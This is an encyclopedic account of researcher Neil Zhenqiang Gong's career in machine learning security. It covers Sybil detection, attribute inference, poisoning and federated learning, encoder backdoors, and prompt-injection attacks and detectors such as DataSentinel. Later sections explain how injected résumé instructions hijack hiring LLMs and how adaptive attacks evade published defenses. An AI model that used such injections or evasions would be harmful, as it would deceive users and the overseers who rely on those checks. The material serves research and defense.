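# The career of Neil Zhenqiang Gong, researcher in machine learning security

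## Education, academic posts and awards

Neil Zhenqiang Gong is a computer security researcher and an associate professor of electrical and computer engineering at Duke University in Durham, North Carolina. He studies the security of machine learning, in which programs learn tasks from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. He began with social networks, studying fake accounts and how much a stranger can find out about a user from public data. He later turned to attacks on machine learning, and most recently to attacks on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

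Gong has been an associate professor at Duke University since 2024, according to his faculty profile, *Neil Gong* (Duke University). In the usual American system, this rank is between assistant professor and full professor. He still held it on July 22, 2026, when the Duke news story *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026) quoted him. He also has a secondary appointment in computer science, meaning a faculty post outside his main department. Duke lists him there as an assistant professor, the rank at which he arrived in 2019, and gives no reason for the difference.

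Most of the public record of Neil Gong's career comes from Gong himself or the universities that hired him. Both have good reason to present it favorably, but their accounts agree on degrees and dates.

### Education

Gong earned a bachelor's degree in computer science from the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) in 2010. He graduated with the Guo Moruo Scholarship, named after the university's first president. On his page at Iowa State University, where he later taught, he called it the highest honor for USTC undergraduates.

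He then completed a PhD in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, in May 2015. His adviser was Dawn Song, a computer security professor who was still writing papers with him ten years later. His dissertation, *Towards Secure and Privacy-Preserving Online Social Networking Services* (Gong, 2015), deals with lost accounts, fake accounts and the prediction of facts that users keep hidden. Song chaired the dissertation committee, which also included John Canny, Deirdre Mulligan and Doug Tygar. In the acknowledgements, Gong gave special thanks to Guang-Zhong Sun, Xing Xie and Jing Yuan, and wrote that Berkeley would have been unlikely to accept him without their mentorship. The title page gives his name as Zhenqiang Gong, but his later papers use Neil Zhenqiang Gong, so a search for one form can miss some of his work.

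At Berkeley, Gong also did research outside security. Duke University's list of his publications includes a 2012 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on how the patterns on cone snail shells evolved, with Song among the co-authors. *WIRED* magazine included a paper of his from that journal in "The Best Scientific Figures in 2012." It was almost certainly the cone snail paper, since Duke lists no other paper of his from that journal.

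Gong's two employers have given different accounts of how his interest in security began. In Iowa State University's *Neil Gong*, a profile from early in his time there, he traced it to his undergraduate years, when social networks were becoming popular. He read in the news that one of them had leaked a large number of passwords, and he saw that one flaw could "put the online safety of millions of users in danger." In Duke University's *Neil Gong* (2019), which introduced him to the campus, the writer placed the start at Berkeley, where Gong "got hooked on the subject."

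The Iowa State and Duke accounts can both be true. A news story can start an interest that a doctoral program then turns into a profession, and "the subject" in Duke's version may well mean machine learning and security together. The Iowa State account is better supported, because it is in Gong's own words and refers to an event, while the line about Berkeley is the Duke writer's. It also fits Gong's dissertation, whose first research chapter is about people who have forgotten their passwords or lost them to an attacker.

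### Iowa State and Duke

Gong became an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering at Iowa State University in the fall of 2015. He also had a courtesy appointment in computer science. Early in his time there, the university reported that his projects included children's online safety and a system to help people find suitable mobile apps. He let students in his lab choose the project that interested them most because, he said, the field had many areas that needed attention.

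He moved to Duke on July 1, 2019, again as an assistant professor. In an interview with the university that month, he listed Google alongside Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon as places with groups in his field. He said he had stayed in academia for the freedom to work on "more fundamental research questions that might take years to pay off commercially."

Any university would welcome that answer from a new professor, but his later choices partly support it. Two years later he won Army funding to look for mathematical guarantees that a model will withstand attack. One threat he had in mind was people putting stickers on traffic signs to fool self-driving cars. In Duke University's *Gong Wins ARO Young Investigator Award to Secure Machine Learning* (2021), he called this "a more futuristic problem" that was not yet affecting anyone's life. A company with a product to ship would have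 found that work harder to justify.

Gong teaches a broader range of subjects than he researches. Duke University lists his courses as including Computer Network Architecture, which both of his departments offer, and Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings, which is close to his research field. Duke promoted him to associate professor in 2024, nine years after his first faculty post.

### Awards

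Gong has received early-career awards, which usually come with money and depend on a proposal or a reputation, and paper awards, which depend on what reviewers thought of a single finished paper. The paper awards are therefore better evidence about the research.

Gong's best-known early-career award is the CAREER award, which he received in 2018 while at Iowa State. The National Science Foundation, the main US government funder of basic research outside medicine, gives it to faculty who do not yet have tenure, for a five-year plan that combines research with teaching. The award is a standard mark of promise for young American computer scientists, and universities consider it when deciding on promotions.

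In 2021 the Army Research Office, which funds basic science for the US Army, gave Gong its Young Investigator Award, worth $360,000 over three years. Duke University said the award would fund work on machine learning methods that are provably secure against tampering with a model's training data and with the inputs it receives once trained.

The Association of Chinese Scholars in Computing named Gong a Rising Star in 2020, an honor for computer scientists early in their careers. Duke University also lists IBM Faculty Awards in 2020 and 2023 and a Facebook Research Award in 2021. Technology companies use awards like these to support university research relevant to their business, usually through a gift to the professor's institution. Gong had declined to join industry, but companies were funding some of his research within about a year of his arrival at Duke.

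In 2017 the organizers of INFOCOM, a large computer networking conference, chose ten papers, including one of his, to fast-track to a journal. The next year he won the best paper award at SADFE, a specialist meeting on digital forensics (recovering evidence from computers and phones).

The 2019 honor was more significant. Gong received an honorable mention for the Distinguished Paper Award at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), one of the four leading academic conferences in computer security. It was presumably for his paper with Binghui Wang and Jinyuan Jia on classifying the members of a network from their connections, the only NDSS paper of his that Duke University lists for that year.

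*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) won the top prize at another of the four conferences, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, in 2025. The paper proposes a way to detect data that contains a prompt injection, which is a set of instructions that an attacker hides in the data to make an LLM do the attacker's task instead of the user's. Gong is the last of the five authors, the place that usually goes to a senior researcher, and Song is the fourth.

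The evidence for the prize is the CV of Yuqi Jia, the paper's second author and Gong's doctoral student, which lists it as a Distinguished Paper. According to Columbia University's *Security Research Recognized at IEEE S&P 2026*, which covers the following year's awards, the honor goes to "a select group of submissions" for their quality, significance and likely influence. Several papers can therefore win in the same year, so the prize does not mean that the judges ranked *DataSentinel* first, but it does place the paper well above the typical one at a selective conference.

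### Machine learning as tool and as target

When Gong arrived at Duke, the university described his research in two parts, a division that is still useful for understanding his papers. In one part, machine learning is a tool that attackers can use to predict what people have deliberately left out of their public profiles, and that defenders can use to detect fake accounts or malicious software.

In the other part, machine learning is itself the target. Some attackers want to steal a model or information about the data it was trained on. A rival may be able to reconstruct the model in a company's app from the outside, and a model trained on medical records may reveal information about the patients. Other attackers want the model to make mistakes, which they can cause in two main ways.

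An attacker can interfere with a model before or after its training ends. Both ways are easiest to see with a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. Its makers collect examples labeled with the right answers, such as photographs of road signs with the name of each sign. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the right ones. The makers then use the model on new inputs.

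In a **poisoning attack**, the attacker interferes before the model is finished, by tampering with the training data or, where many devices train one model together, with the updates the devices send in. The finished model then behaves in a way that suits the attacker. Duke University gave the example of an email filter. Someone adds messages to the training data that all contain a particular line of code and are labeled "safe." The filter learns to treat that line as a sign of safety, so the attacker can then get malware past it by including the line.

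To create an **adversarial example**, an attacker leaves the trained model unchanged and alters the input slightly so that the model misclassifies it. For example, a driver still recognizes a stop sign with some stickers on it, but the software in a self-driving car may take it for a speed limit sign. Let *f* be the classifier, *x* the original image and *y* its correct label, so that *f*(*x*) = *y*. The attacker looks for a change δ, no larger than some small limit ε, for which *f*(*x* + δ) is something other than *y*. The limit matters because a big enough change would turn the image into a picture of something else, and a different answer would then be correct.

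The Army was paying for work on provable defenses, which come with a theorem about the attacks they withstand. Most defenses are tested only against known attacks, so a better attack may defeat them. In malware detection somebody usually finds one, and Gong told Duke University that people in that field are always looking for ways around a security classifier. Against adversarial examples, the theorem guarantees that *f*(*x* + δ) equals *f*(*x*) for every change δ up to the size ε, including changes that no attacker has tried yet. Against poisoning, it guarantees that the model's answer stays the same as long as the attacker has altered no more than a certain number of training examples. Randomized smoothing, one technique Gong was pursuing, adds random noise and takes a vote over many answers, so a small change is unlikely to alter the result.

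Gong said at the time that the aim was to "guarantee that the resulting AI will make correct predictions." The theorems guarantee only that the model's answer will not change when an image is altered within a set limit. If the model was wrong about the original image, it will also be wrong about the altered one. The theorems also do not cover changes larger than the limit, which an attacker could make.

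From early on, Gong made use of the fact that a tool of attack can also be a target. In the 2019 interview with Duke University, he discussed companies that mine social media profiles to infer facts their owners never gave, and suggested that users might protect themselves by adding a few pieces of false information. He said the open question was "how many pieces are needed and what types of information work best." The company's prediction model is a classifier, so it can be fooled. The user's false entries are adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input chosen to make the model get it wrong.

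## Research on fake accounts and private data in social networks

Gong's work on fake accounts and private data began at Berkeley, where he took part in two large studies published in 2012.

### Two studies at Berkeley

In *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012) tested whether writing style is enough to identify an anonymous author among 100,000 candidates. Almost all earlier research had used a few hundred at most. Gong was the third of seven authors. The first, Arvind Narayanan, then a computer scientist at Stanford, told a WNYC radio host that the team had collected blog posts and tried to compress each writer's style into a unique fingerprint. In a blog post, *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), he gave the example of "since" and "because", which are nearly interchangeable but which people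 use at different rates.

The program identified the right author in over 20% of cases, compared with a one in 100,000 chance for a random guess. In about 35% of cases, the right author was among its top 20 guesses, few enough for a person to check by hand. When the program skipped texts for which it had low confidence, over 80% of its guesses were right, but it identified only half as many authors, or about one in ten. Matching different blogs by the same person was harder and worked in about 12% of cases. That last figure is probably the most relevant to whistleblowers, since few people would post secrets on a blog that carries their name.

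The other study, *Evolution of Social-Attribute Networks* (Gong, Mittal and colleagues, 2012), followed Google+ from its first days. Google opened the network to invited users on June 28, 2011, and to all adults on September 20. The team collected public friend lists and profiles from July 6 to October 11, in 79 daily snapshots, the last of which covered about 30 million users. Google announced 40 million users in mid-October, so the team had most of the network.

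The network included attributes as well as people. Each employer, school, major and city was a point linked to every user who had listed it on a profile. The network grew rapidly in the first 20 days, more steadily while newcomers still needed an invitation, and rapidly again after the public opening. A one-way link was almost twice as likely to become mutual if the two users shared an attribute, and people with the same employer formed much tighter groups than people from the same city.

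Only about 22% of Google+ users had filled in any of the four attributes. But if colleagues tend to link to each other, a stranger can guess someone's employer from their links. Gong later used this pattern and the Google+ data to predict attributes that users had left blank. The Gong Lab at Duke offers the data for download.

### Detecting fake accounts

A **Sybil account** is a fake account on a social network, often one of many that the same attacker runs. Attackers use these accounts to send spam, collect private data or make something look popular. A platform can look for them by examining profiles and posts, but attackers can imitate normal users. Gong worked mainly on methods that examine friendships instead.

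These methods treat each account as a node and each friendship as a link. The platform first labels a few accounts, such as verified users as real and known spammers as fake, and leaves the rest undecided. A program then repeatedly updates its estimate for every account from the estimates for that account's friends, which spreads suspicion from the known fakes and trust from the known real users across the network. Once the estimates stop changing, the platform can rank its accounts by suspicion, and its staff can check them starting with the most suspicious.

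All this assumes that fake accounts have few links to real users. An attacker can link fake accounts to each other at will, but a friendship with a real user needs that user's consent. If most people refuse, the fakes form a cluster with few ties to everyone else, so little suspicion spreads from them to real users.

*SybilBelief* (Gong, Frank and Mittal, 2013; journal version 2014) presented a method for detecting fake accounts that could learn from both known real accounts and known fakes. Most earlier methods could use only one or the other. SybilBelief also tolerated mistakes in the labels. In one test on a computer-generated network, the researchers supplied 100 labels of each kind and made 49% of them wrong. SybilBelief let through about three times as many fakes as it did with correct labels, but it rejected fewer than three of the 1,000 real accounts.

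The fake accounts in these tests were all artificial. Gong and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and explained that they could not easily get a network of trusted friendships in which they knew which accounts were fake.

SybilBelief was also slow. It stored separate messages for both directions of every link, and its estimates could swing back and forth without settling. At Iowa State, Gong and his students replaced it with SybilSCAR, which keeps one estimate per account. This was the 2017 INFOCOM paper that the conference fast-tracked to a journal. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2018), in *Structure-based Sybil Detection in Social Networks via Local Rule-based Propagation*, the journal version, gave this rule for updating an account *u*:

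*p*(*u*) = *q*(*u*) + 2 × Σ *w*(*v*, *u*) × *p*(*v*), where the sum runs over all friends *v* of *u*.

Here *p*(*u*) is the current estimate that *u* is fake, *q*(*u*) is its starting value, and *w*(*v*, *u*) reflects how likely the two friends are to be of the same kind. All three are probabilities with 0.5 subtracted, so a positive *p* points to a fake account, a negative *p* to a real one, and zero to neither. In experiments, Wang and colleagues started accounts labeled "fake" at +0.1, those labeled "real" at −0.1 and the rest at zero.

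In an example chain of three accounts, A is friends with B, B is friends with C, and only A has a label, "fake". The value of *w* is 0.1 for both links, which means friends have a 60% chance of being the same kind. On each pass, an account's estimate becomes its starting value plus one fifth of the sum of its friends' previous estimates.

On the first pass B rises to 0.2 × (0.1 + 0) = 0.02, while C stays at zero because B was still at zero. On the second pass C rises to 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004, and A gains the same amount from B. On the third, B reaches 0.2 × (0.104 + 0.004) = 0.0216. Adding back the 0.5 gives ordinary probabilities:

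| | A (labeled fake) | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Pass 1 | 0.600 | 0.520 | 0.500 |
| Pass 2 | 0.604 | 0.520 | 0.504 |
| Pass 3 and after | 0.604 | 0.522 | 0.504 |

The estimates fall with distance from A, so the ranking is sensible. But SybilSCAR classifies any account above 0.5 as fake, which here includes all three because none is labeled "real". If C has a "real" label, its effect on B exactly cancels A's, and B stays at 0.5. The estimates converge because the links are weak. Wang and colleagues proved that this always happens if *w* is less than 1 divided by twice the largest number of friends any account has. In this chain, that limit is 0.25.

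This time the researchers also tested on real data, a copy of the Twitter network with 41.7 million users and 1.2 billion links. They labeled the 205,355 suspended accounts fake and the 36 million active ones real. Of the 10,000 accounts that SybilSCAR ranked as most suspicious, 95.8% were fake by these labels, compared with 77.5% for SybilBelief and 0.33% for SybilRank, an older method that learns only from real accounts. About 0.6% of the labeled accounts were fake, so SybilRank did worse than picking accounts at random.

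Twitter was a hard test for methods that spread trust and suspicion along links, because they assume that fake accounts have few links to real users. The average fake account on Twitter had about 182 such links, while the average account had only 58 links in total. Anyone can follow anyone on Twitter, and a follow in either direction counted as a link. With so many links between the two groups, trust spreads to fake accounts and suspicion spreads to real ones. Other researchers had already found that friendships on RenRen, a Chinese social network, broke the assumption and that these methods worked poorly there.

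SybilSCAR did better than its rivals, but it was far from perfect across the whole network. Given one random fake account and one random real one, it ranked the fake as more suspicious 80% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Wang and colleagues got this result by training the methods on equal numbers of fake and real accounts. When they used a random sample instead, in which real accounts vastly outnumbered fakes, every method did worse than chance. Fake accounts that Twitter had missed also counted as real, so the scores partly measure agreement with Twitter's moderators.

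The paper includes a theorem that limits how many fakes can go undetected, and the limit is proportional to the number of links between fakes and real users. The theorem covers a simplified variant of SybilSCAR, but not the version that performed best. A platform can make the assumption more realistic by counting only friends who interact, or by removing the obvious fakes first. An attacker can also change the links, as Gong and Binghui Wang showed in a 2019 attack on such detectors.

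### Predicting what users hide

Friends tend to be alike, which helps a platform find fake accounts but also puts real users' privacy at risk. In an **attribute inference attack**, someone uses a person's public data to predict details that person has kept private, such as their location or political views. The attacker might be an advertiser, a data broker or a criminal who wants to write a convincing phishing email.

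Earlier attacks had used either a person's friends or their behavior, such as the pages they liked. Gong and Liu (2016) combined the two in *You are Who You Know and How You Behave*. They kept only the mutual friendships in one of the Google+ snapshots, which left 1.1 million users. They then collected these users' Google Play reviews of apps, books, films and other items, about 3.6 million after they dropped the rarest items. They tried to predict users' majors, employers and cities from the friendships and reviews.

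The attack works like a vote in which the target starts with all the votes. In each round, everyone who holds votes divides them equally among their friends, people who reviewed the same items, and people who list the same attributes, with each of these three groups getting an equal share. A tenth of all votes returns to the target each round, which keeps the votes among people close to the target in the network. After 20 rounds, everyone gives their votes to the cities on their profiles, and the city with the most votes is the prediction. Gong and Liu proved that if no votes were returned to the target, the attack would end up predicting the same city for everybody.

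In 57% of cases, the attack correctly named a city where the user had lived, out of 70 possible cities. The figure rose to over 92% when the attacker targeted only the half of users with the clearest vote. Hiding one's own friend list offers little protection, because the same friendships may appear on other people's lists.

Attacks based on a user's friends worked much better than attacks based on behavior, meaning the items the user had reviewed. Averaged over majors, employers and cities, the combined attack beat the best attack based on friends by 7 percentage points and the best attack based on behavior by 22. The people in the test were fairly easy targets because they had all reviewed at least five items, while two thirds of the users in the data had reviewed nothing. Gong and Liu could check predictions only for people who had made the information public, so the success rate may be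 different for people who hide it.

In 2017 the group applied a method from its work on detecting fake accounts to the same problem. *AttriInfer* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2017) used Markov random fields, the type of model behind SybilBelief, to show how attackers could predict private attributes.

### AttriGuard

Jia and Gong (2018) then developed *AttriGuard*, a defense that protects users' privacy by using adversarial examples to fool the attacker's classifier. Researchers generally treated such examples as a danger, and Jia and Gong described their work as the first to use them to defend privacy. This was an important change for Gong, whose earlier work on social networks had depended on machine learning being accurate.

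AttriGuard, which a user might run as a browser extension, makes small changes to the user's public data. It works in two phases and has no access to the attacker's model or the user's true city. Jia and Gong withheld the true city from the program so that a break-in would not expose every user's secrets.

In the first phase, AttriGuard trains its own classifier on people who have published their cities. Then, for each possible city, it looks for the fewest changes to the user's app ratings that would make this classifier predict that city. It changes one rating at a time, choosing whichever change pushes the prediction furthest toward that city. Changes that fool one classifier often fool another trained for the same task, so they will probably work on the attacker's model too.

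In the second phase, AttriGuard picks one of the cities at random and makes the changes for it. Always picking the cheapest wrong city would be predictable, and AttriGuard does not know which cities are wrong anyway. It would ideally pick each city *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, the share of people who live there, so that the attacker would learn nothing about this particular user. But some cities take many changes, and the user sets a limit β on the average number. If city *i* takes *n*ᵢ changes, AttriGuard picks it with probability

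*M*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ / (μ*n*ᵢ + λ),

where it chooses the constants μ and λ so that the probabilities add up to 1 and the average number of changes equals β. Cities that take more changes therefore come up less often.

Suppose there are two equally common cities. The user's ratings already point to the first, and eight changes would make them point to the second. Picking each city half the time requires four changes on average. If the average is limited to two, AttriGuard can pick the second city only a quarter of the time and otherwise leaves the data alone. One user may therefore get no changes and another may get many.

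Jia and Gong tested AttriGuard on 16,238 Google Play users from 25 cities, who had rated about 23 apps on average. Without a defense, three standard classifiers predicted the right city for 39% to 44% of users. Always guessing the most popular city was right for 10%. When AttriGuard changed three or four ratings per user on average, several of the attacks did worse than that guess. AttriGuard needed far fewer changes than four earlier defenses for the same protection.

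In his 2019 interview with Duke, Gong said it was an open question how many false entries users would need, but he and Jia already had an estimate of three or four for ratings. Whether that is a small number is debatable, since a typical user in the test would have one false or altered rating for every six or seven genuine ones.

The Duke Chronicle's *Duke researchers use machine learning to defend personal information* reported that the changes made the predictions no better than a random guess, but the paper compared them with guessing the most popular city. The attacker still does better than a random choice among 25 cities, which would be right 4% of the time, but only by knowing which cities are popular.

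Jia and Gong tested several ways an attacker who knows about AttriGuard could adapt. Training the attacker's model on altered data made almost no difference. An attack that first cleaned the ratings, by looking for patterns that normal users share, held up better as the number of changes rose, but its accuracy started at only 27% and also fell toward 10%. The defense still kept the attacker's accuracy below 15% when the attacker and the defender had learned from entirely different people.

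Jia and Gong conceded that someone might find a better way to detect the changes, and that classifiers that are harder to fool would require more changes. They had also tested only data that a user publishes once, and an attacker who watches a profile for months might learn more. Gong told the Duke Chronicle that some data is out of a user's control, and gave the example of malware that works out a password from the sound of typing.

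Jia and Gong suggested wider uses for the idea in *Defending against Machine Learning based Inference Attacks via Adversarial Examples* (2019), including protecting people whose records a company has used to train a model. An attacker can sometimes tell from a model's answers whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Attackers usually do this with a classifier, which adversarial examples may also be able to fool.

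## Research on attacks against machine learning and language models

Gong began studying attacks on machine learning while still working on social networks. In 2017, when he was at Iowa State, he and his co-authors presented a poisoning attack on recommender systems at NDSS. These systems suggest videos or products based partly on which items the same people viewed, so an attacker who generates enough fake visits can get an item recommended to people who would otherwise never see it. A second paper, in 2018, described an attack on recommenders that represent users and items as a network.

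### Fooling their own detectors

The two subjects overlap most in a paper by Wang and Gong (2019), *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure*. They attacked a detector with essentially the same update rule as SybilSCAR, the group's own method for finding fake accounts. The attacker runs some fake accounts, wants certain ones to pass as real, and can add or remove links at a cost. Wang and Gong looked for the lowest-cost set of changes that would work, and approximated it because finding the exact answer would take too much computing.

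In the main tests, the attacker had 100 accounts to protect and could change up to 20 links for each. The detector caught all of them before the attack. After the attack, it missed 78% of them on a Facebook network with artificial fake accounts if the attacker had picked the accounts at random, and 94% if they formed a connected group. On a Twitter network with real fake accounts, it missed 85% and 88% in the same two cases. Changing links at random had almost no effect.

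Wang and Gong also ran a version in which links to real users cost more. A link between two fake accounts cost 1, a link to a real account the attacker had already hijacked cost 10, and a link to any other real user cost 100. With randomly picked accounts, the detector still missed 60% on Facebook and 82% on Twitter. Wang and Gong acknowledge that these costs were arbitrary, so the results can't be used to estimate what such an attack would cost on a real platform.

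The same changes fooled detectors that Wang and Gong had not targeted. On the Facebook network, the method behind SybilBelief missed 92% of the connected group, and the method from the group's 2019 NDSS paper missed 93%. A neural network designed for graphs did better, missing 54%. The paper only sketched possible defenses.

### Federated learning and FLTrust

By 2020 the group was also studying federated learning, in which many devices train one shared model without handing over their private data. Google has used it to predict the next word on its Android keyboard. In each round, a server sends the current model to the devices. Each device adjusts the model using its own data and sends back an update, a list of its changes to the model's internal numbers. The server combines the updates and applies the result to the shared model.

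The standard way to combine the devices' updates is to average them, giving more weight to devices with more data. A single malicious device can then change the model arbitrarily by sending a large enough update. Earlier defenses filtered out outliers. One of them, Krum, keeps only the update closest to its neighbors, and another takes the median of each parameter across the updates.

In a 2020 study of poisoned updates, the group found that an attacker could get past these defenses by designing the updates around the server's rule. In a later test on handwritten digits, the attack designed for Krum raised the model's error rate from 10% to 90%, which is no better than guessing among ten digits.

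Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) argued in *FLTrust*, presented at NDSS in 2021, that the older defenses failed because the server had no trusted reference. Any device might be malicious, so comparing devices with one another could not show which ones were honest. They proposed that the company collect around 100 clean examples itself. In each round, the server trains on these examples as a device would and produces its own update, *g*₀.

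An update can be pictured as an arrow, with a direction and a length, and an attacker can tamper with both. FLTrust first gives each device *i* a trust score based on the direction of its update *g*ᵢ:

*TS*ᵢ = max(0, cos(*g*ᵢ, *g*₀)).

The cosine is 1 if the two arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Negative values become zero, so an update that pulls against the server's own counts for nothing. FLTrust then rescales every update to the length of *g*₀, which removes the advantage of sending a huge one. Finally, it averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust:

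*g* = Σ *TS*ᵢ × (‖*g*₀‖ / ‖*g*ᵢ‖) × *g*ᵢ, divided by Σ *TS*ᵢ.

The bars stand for length. The server multiplies *g* by a step size and adds the result to the model.

Real updates contain thousands or millions of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the server's update is (1, 0) and three devices reply:

| Device | Update | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) |
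| B, honest | (2, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| C, malicious | (−10, 0) | 0 | (−1, 0) |

FLTrust adds 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) to 1 × (1, 0) and divides by 1.8, which gives about (0.91, 0.27). A plain average of the original updates gives (−2.4, 0.2), so with plain averaging, C alone would have moved the model backwards.

The median would also have withstood this attack, giving (0.8, 0). But if B were malicious too and sent the same (−10, 0), the median would be (−10, 0), while FLTrust would ignore both attackers and use A's update. Unlike the median, FLTrust doesn't need an honest majority, provided that the server's examples are good.

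The rule's rescaling makes small updates larger as well as large ones smaller. Cao and colleagues wanted this because they expected small updates to come mostly from honest devices. They also left the server's own update, which was based on only 100 examples, out of the average. Its trust score would always be 1, so including it would reduce the influence of honest devices with far more data.

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets. On handwritten digits, the model's error rate was 4% under every attack they tried, the same as ordinary averaging with no attack. It stayed at 4% when 60% of the devices worked together on an attack designed specifically against FLTrust. That attack was a serious test because they built it with the method from the group's 2020 study, though they were also choosing how to attack their own defense.

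The paper also proves a limit on how far any number of malicious devices can push the final model from the best one. The proof assumes that the error being minimized is bowl-shaped, which is generally untrue of neural networks, and that the server's examples come from the same distribution as the devices' data. The evidence that FLTrust protects neural networks therefore comes from experiments. These also showed that it works only when the server's examples are reasonably representative. Such examples might be hard to collect for a company whose users differ greatly from one another.

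### From shared models to prompt injection

Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, extended the group's work to foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and reuse for many tasks. They targeted an image encoder, a model that turns a picture into a list of numbers that other people can use to build classifiers. They showed that an attacker could plant a backdoor in the encoder, a hidden flaw that takes effect only when an image contains a mark the attacker has chosen. Classifiers built on the encoder inherited the flaw. In one test, 99% of marked images got the label the attacker wanted. Accuracy on normal images usually fell by no more than one percentage point. The attack also worked on copies of encoders released by Google and OpenAI, and the three existing defenses the researchers tried were not enough to stop it. It threatens only developers who take an encoder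 from an untrusted source, but few of them could train a large one themselves.

LLMs take instructions in ordinary language, which gave attackers a simpler option. In *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, Liu, Jia and colleagues set out to replace case studies with a definition of prompt injection and a common test. They posted the paper in 2023 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2024.

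In their definition, an application joins an instruction *s* to some data *x* and sends both to a model *f*, which returns *f*(*s* ⊕ *x*). The symbol ⊕ means that one text follows the other. The target task is what the user wants done. The attacker wants the model to do a different task, the injected task, and can change only the data. A **prompt injection** replaces *x* with altered data *x*′ so that *f*(*s* ⊕ *x*′) completes the injected task instead.

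For example, a hiring manager might ask an LLM whether an applicant has three years' experience with a certain programming tool. The manager's question is the instruction and the résumé is the data. An applicant without the experience could hide an instruction in the résumé telling the model to answer yes. The model receives the question and the résumé as one text, with no firm boundary between instruction and data.

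The definition lets researchers measure an attack's success by how often the model completes the injected task. Liu and colleagues tested five attacks on ten models this way. They used seven tasks, including spam detection, grammar correction and summarization. Each could be the target or the injected task, which made 49 combinations. The most effective attack was a new one that combined the other four.

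None of the ten defenses they tested was good enough. Five were designed to stop the model from following injected instructions, but they either gave limited protection or made the application worse at its normal work. The other five were designed to detect altered data. Most missed many attacks or raised many false alarms, but known-answer detection did well in some cases, and the group based its own detector on it.

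### DataSentinel

Yohei Nakajima first suggested known-answer detection in a 2022 social media post. Before the application uses a piece of data, a second LLM receives it along with an instruction to repeat a secret string and ignore everything else. If the LLM repeats the string, the data is probably clean; otherwise, something in the data has probably kept the LLM from following the instruction.

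In *DataSentinel*, the 2025 prizewinner, Liu and colleagues improved this test by training the second LLM to follow injected instructions more readily, so that it more reliably fails to return the secret string when the input contains such instructions. This tendency would be a serious flaw in the model that does the user's work, but the second LLM is used only for detection.

They trained it as a game against a simulated attacker. In each round the attacker, who knows everything about the detector, looks for altered data that will mislead the application while the detector still repeats the string. The detector then trains on that data and on clean data. In simplified form, the game is

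min over *g* of [ max over *x*′ of ( −*K*(*x*′) − α*T*(*x*′) ) + β*K*(*x*) ].

Here *g* is the detector, *x* is clean data and *x*′ is altered data. *K* measures how far the detector is from repeating the string, and *T* measures how far the application's model is from completing the attacker's task. The attacker wants both *K*(*x*′) and *T*(*x*′) to be small. Training raises *K*(*x*′), so that the detector fails on altered data, and lowers *K*(*x*), so that it succeeds on clean data. The constants α and β set the balance, and Liu and colleagues used 1 for both. Three rounds took about three hours on one graphics processor, which would cost about 90 cents to rent.

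In tests against nine existing attacks, DataSentinel missed at most 7% of altered data in any setting and raised almost no false alarms. Known-answer detection with an ordinary LLM missed up to 21% and wrongly flagged up to 10% of clean data. PromptGuard, a detector from Meta, missed no altered data, but only because it flagged most data, including 60% to 100% of clean data, depending on the task.

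Liu and colleagues then tested DataSentinel against attacks designed to evade it. It missed no more than 6% of them, except when the user's task and the attacker's task were both sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative), where it missed 87%. In that case, the attacker needs to change only the answer, so the altered text may contain no instruction for the detector to follow. The attack is then an ordinary adversarial example. This exception matters in practice because it includes attackers who want a hostile review to be classified as friendly.

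A detector of this kind flags a whole document without showing which part was injected. *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a second stage that finds the injected part, so that an investigator can trace it or the application can delete it and continue. It cuts the document into segments and checks them in growing groups with a modified DataSentinel. Grouping is essential because even the modified detector missed 63% of contaminated segments when it checked them one at a time. In a test with simulated office assistants that used the Slack messaging service, deleting what PromptLocate found cut the attackers' success rate from 92% to 5%. But PromptLocate runs only on documents the detector has already flagged, so it can't find attacks that the detector misses.

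### How well the defenses hold up

In May 2025, Gong and his co-authors argued in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) that researchers had not been testing defenses rigorously enough. Two well-known defenses, StruQ and SecAlign, retrain an LLM to ignore injected instructions. Their developers had tested them mainly with a single injected instruction, which told the model to print a fixed phrase.

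When tests used more varied instructions and attacks adapted to each defense, the attack success rate against StruQ reached 100%. Against SecAlign, it was 46% on one benchmark and 88% on the other. Both defenses also made the model noticeably worse at ordinary tasks. OpenAI had built another defense, Instruction Hierarchy, into GPT-4o mini, and an existing attack succeeded against it about 70% of the time without special adaptation.

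The detectors did no better. PromptGuard flagged more than 80% of clean data. Attention Tracker, which monitors how an LLM's attention shifts between parts of its input, performed perfectly on one benchmark but missed 69% of attacks on the other. After the researchers adapted their attack to Attention Tracker, it missed nearly all attacks on both benchmarks.

All five defenses came from other groups. The paper cites DataSentinel but reports no tests of it, although all five of DataSentinel's authors worked on the evaluation.

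The DataSentinel paper had already followed much of the advice by reporting misses and false alarms separately and including adapted attacks, so the omission is less serious than it looks. However, Gong and his coauthors had chosen those attacks themselves.

Other researchers soon tested DataSentinel and got worse results. *PromptSleuth* (2025) found that it made no errors on its own benchmark but missed up to 67% of attacks on another dataset. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) reported that it failed to generalize to one kind of attack, and attributed this to training on a single style of injected instruction. That explanation fits poorly with Liu and colleagues' account, in which the simulated attacker kept changing its text. Both teams were promoting rival defenses, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini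 and colleagues also got past DataSentinel and 11 other defenses.

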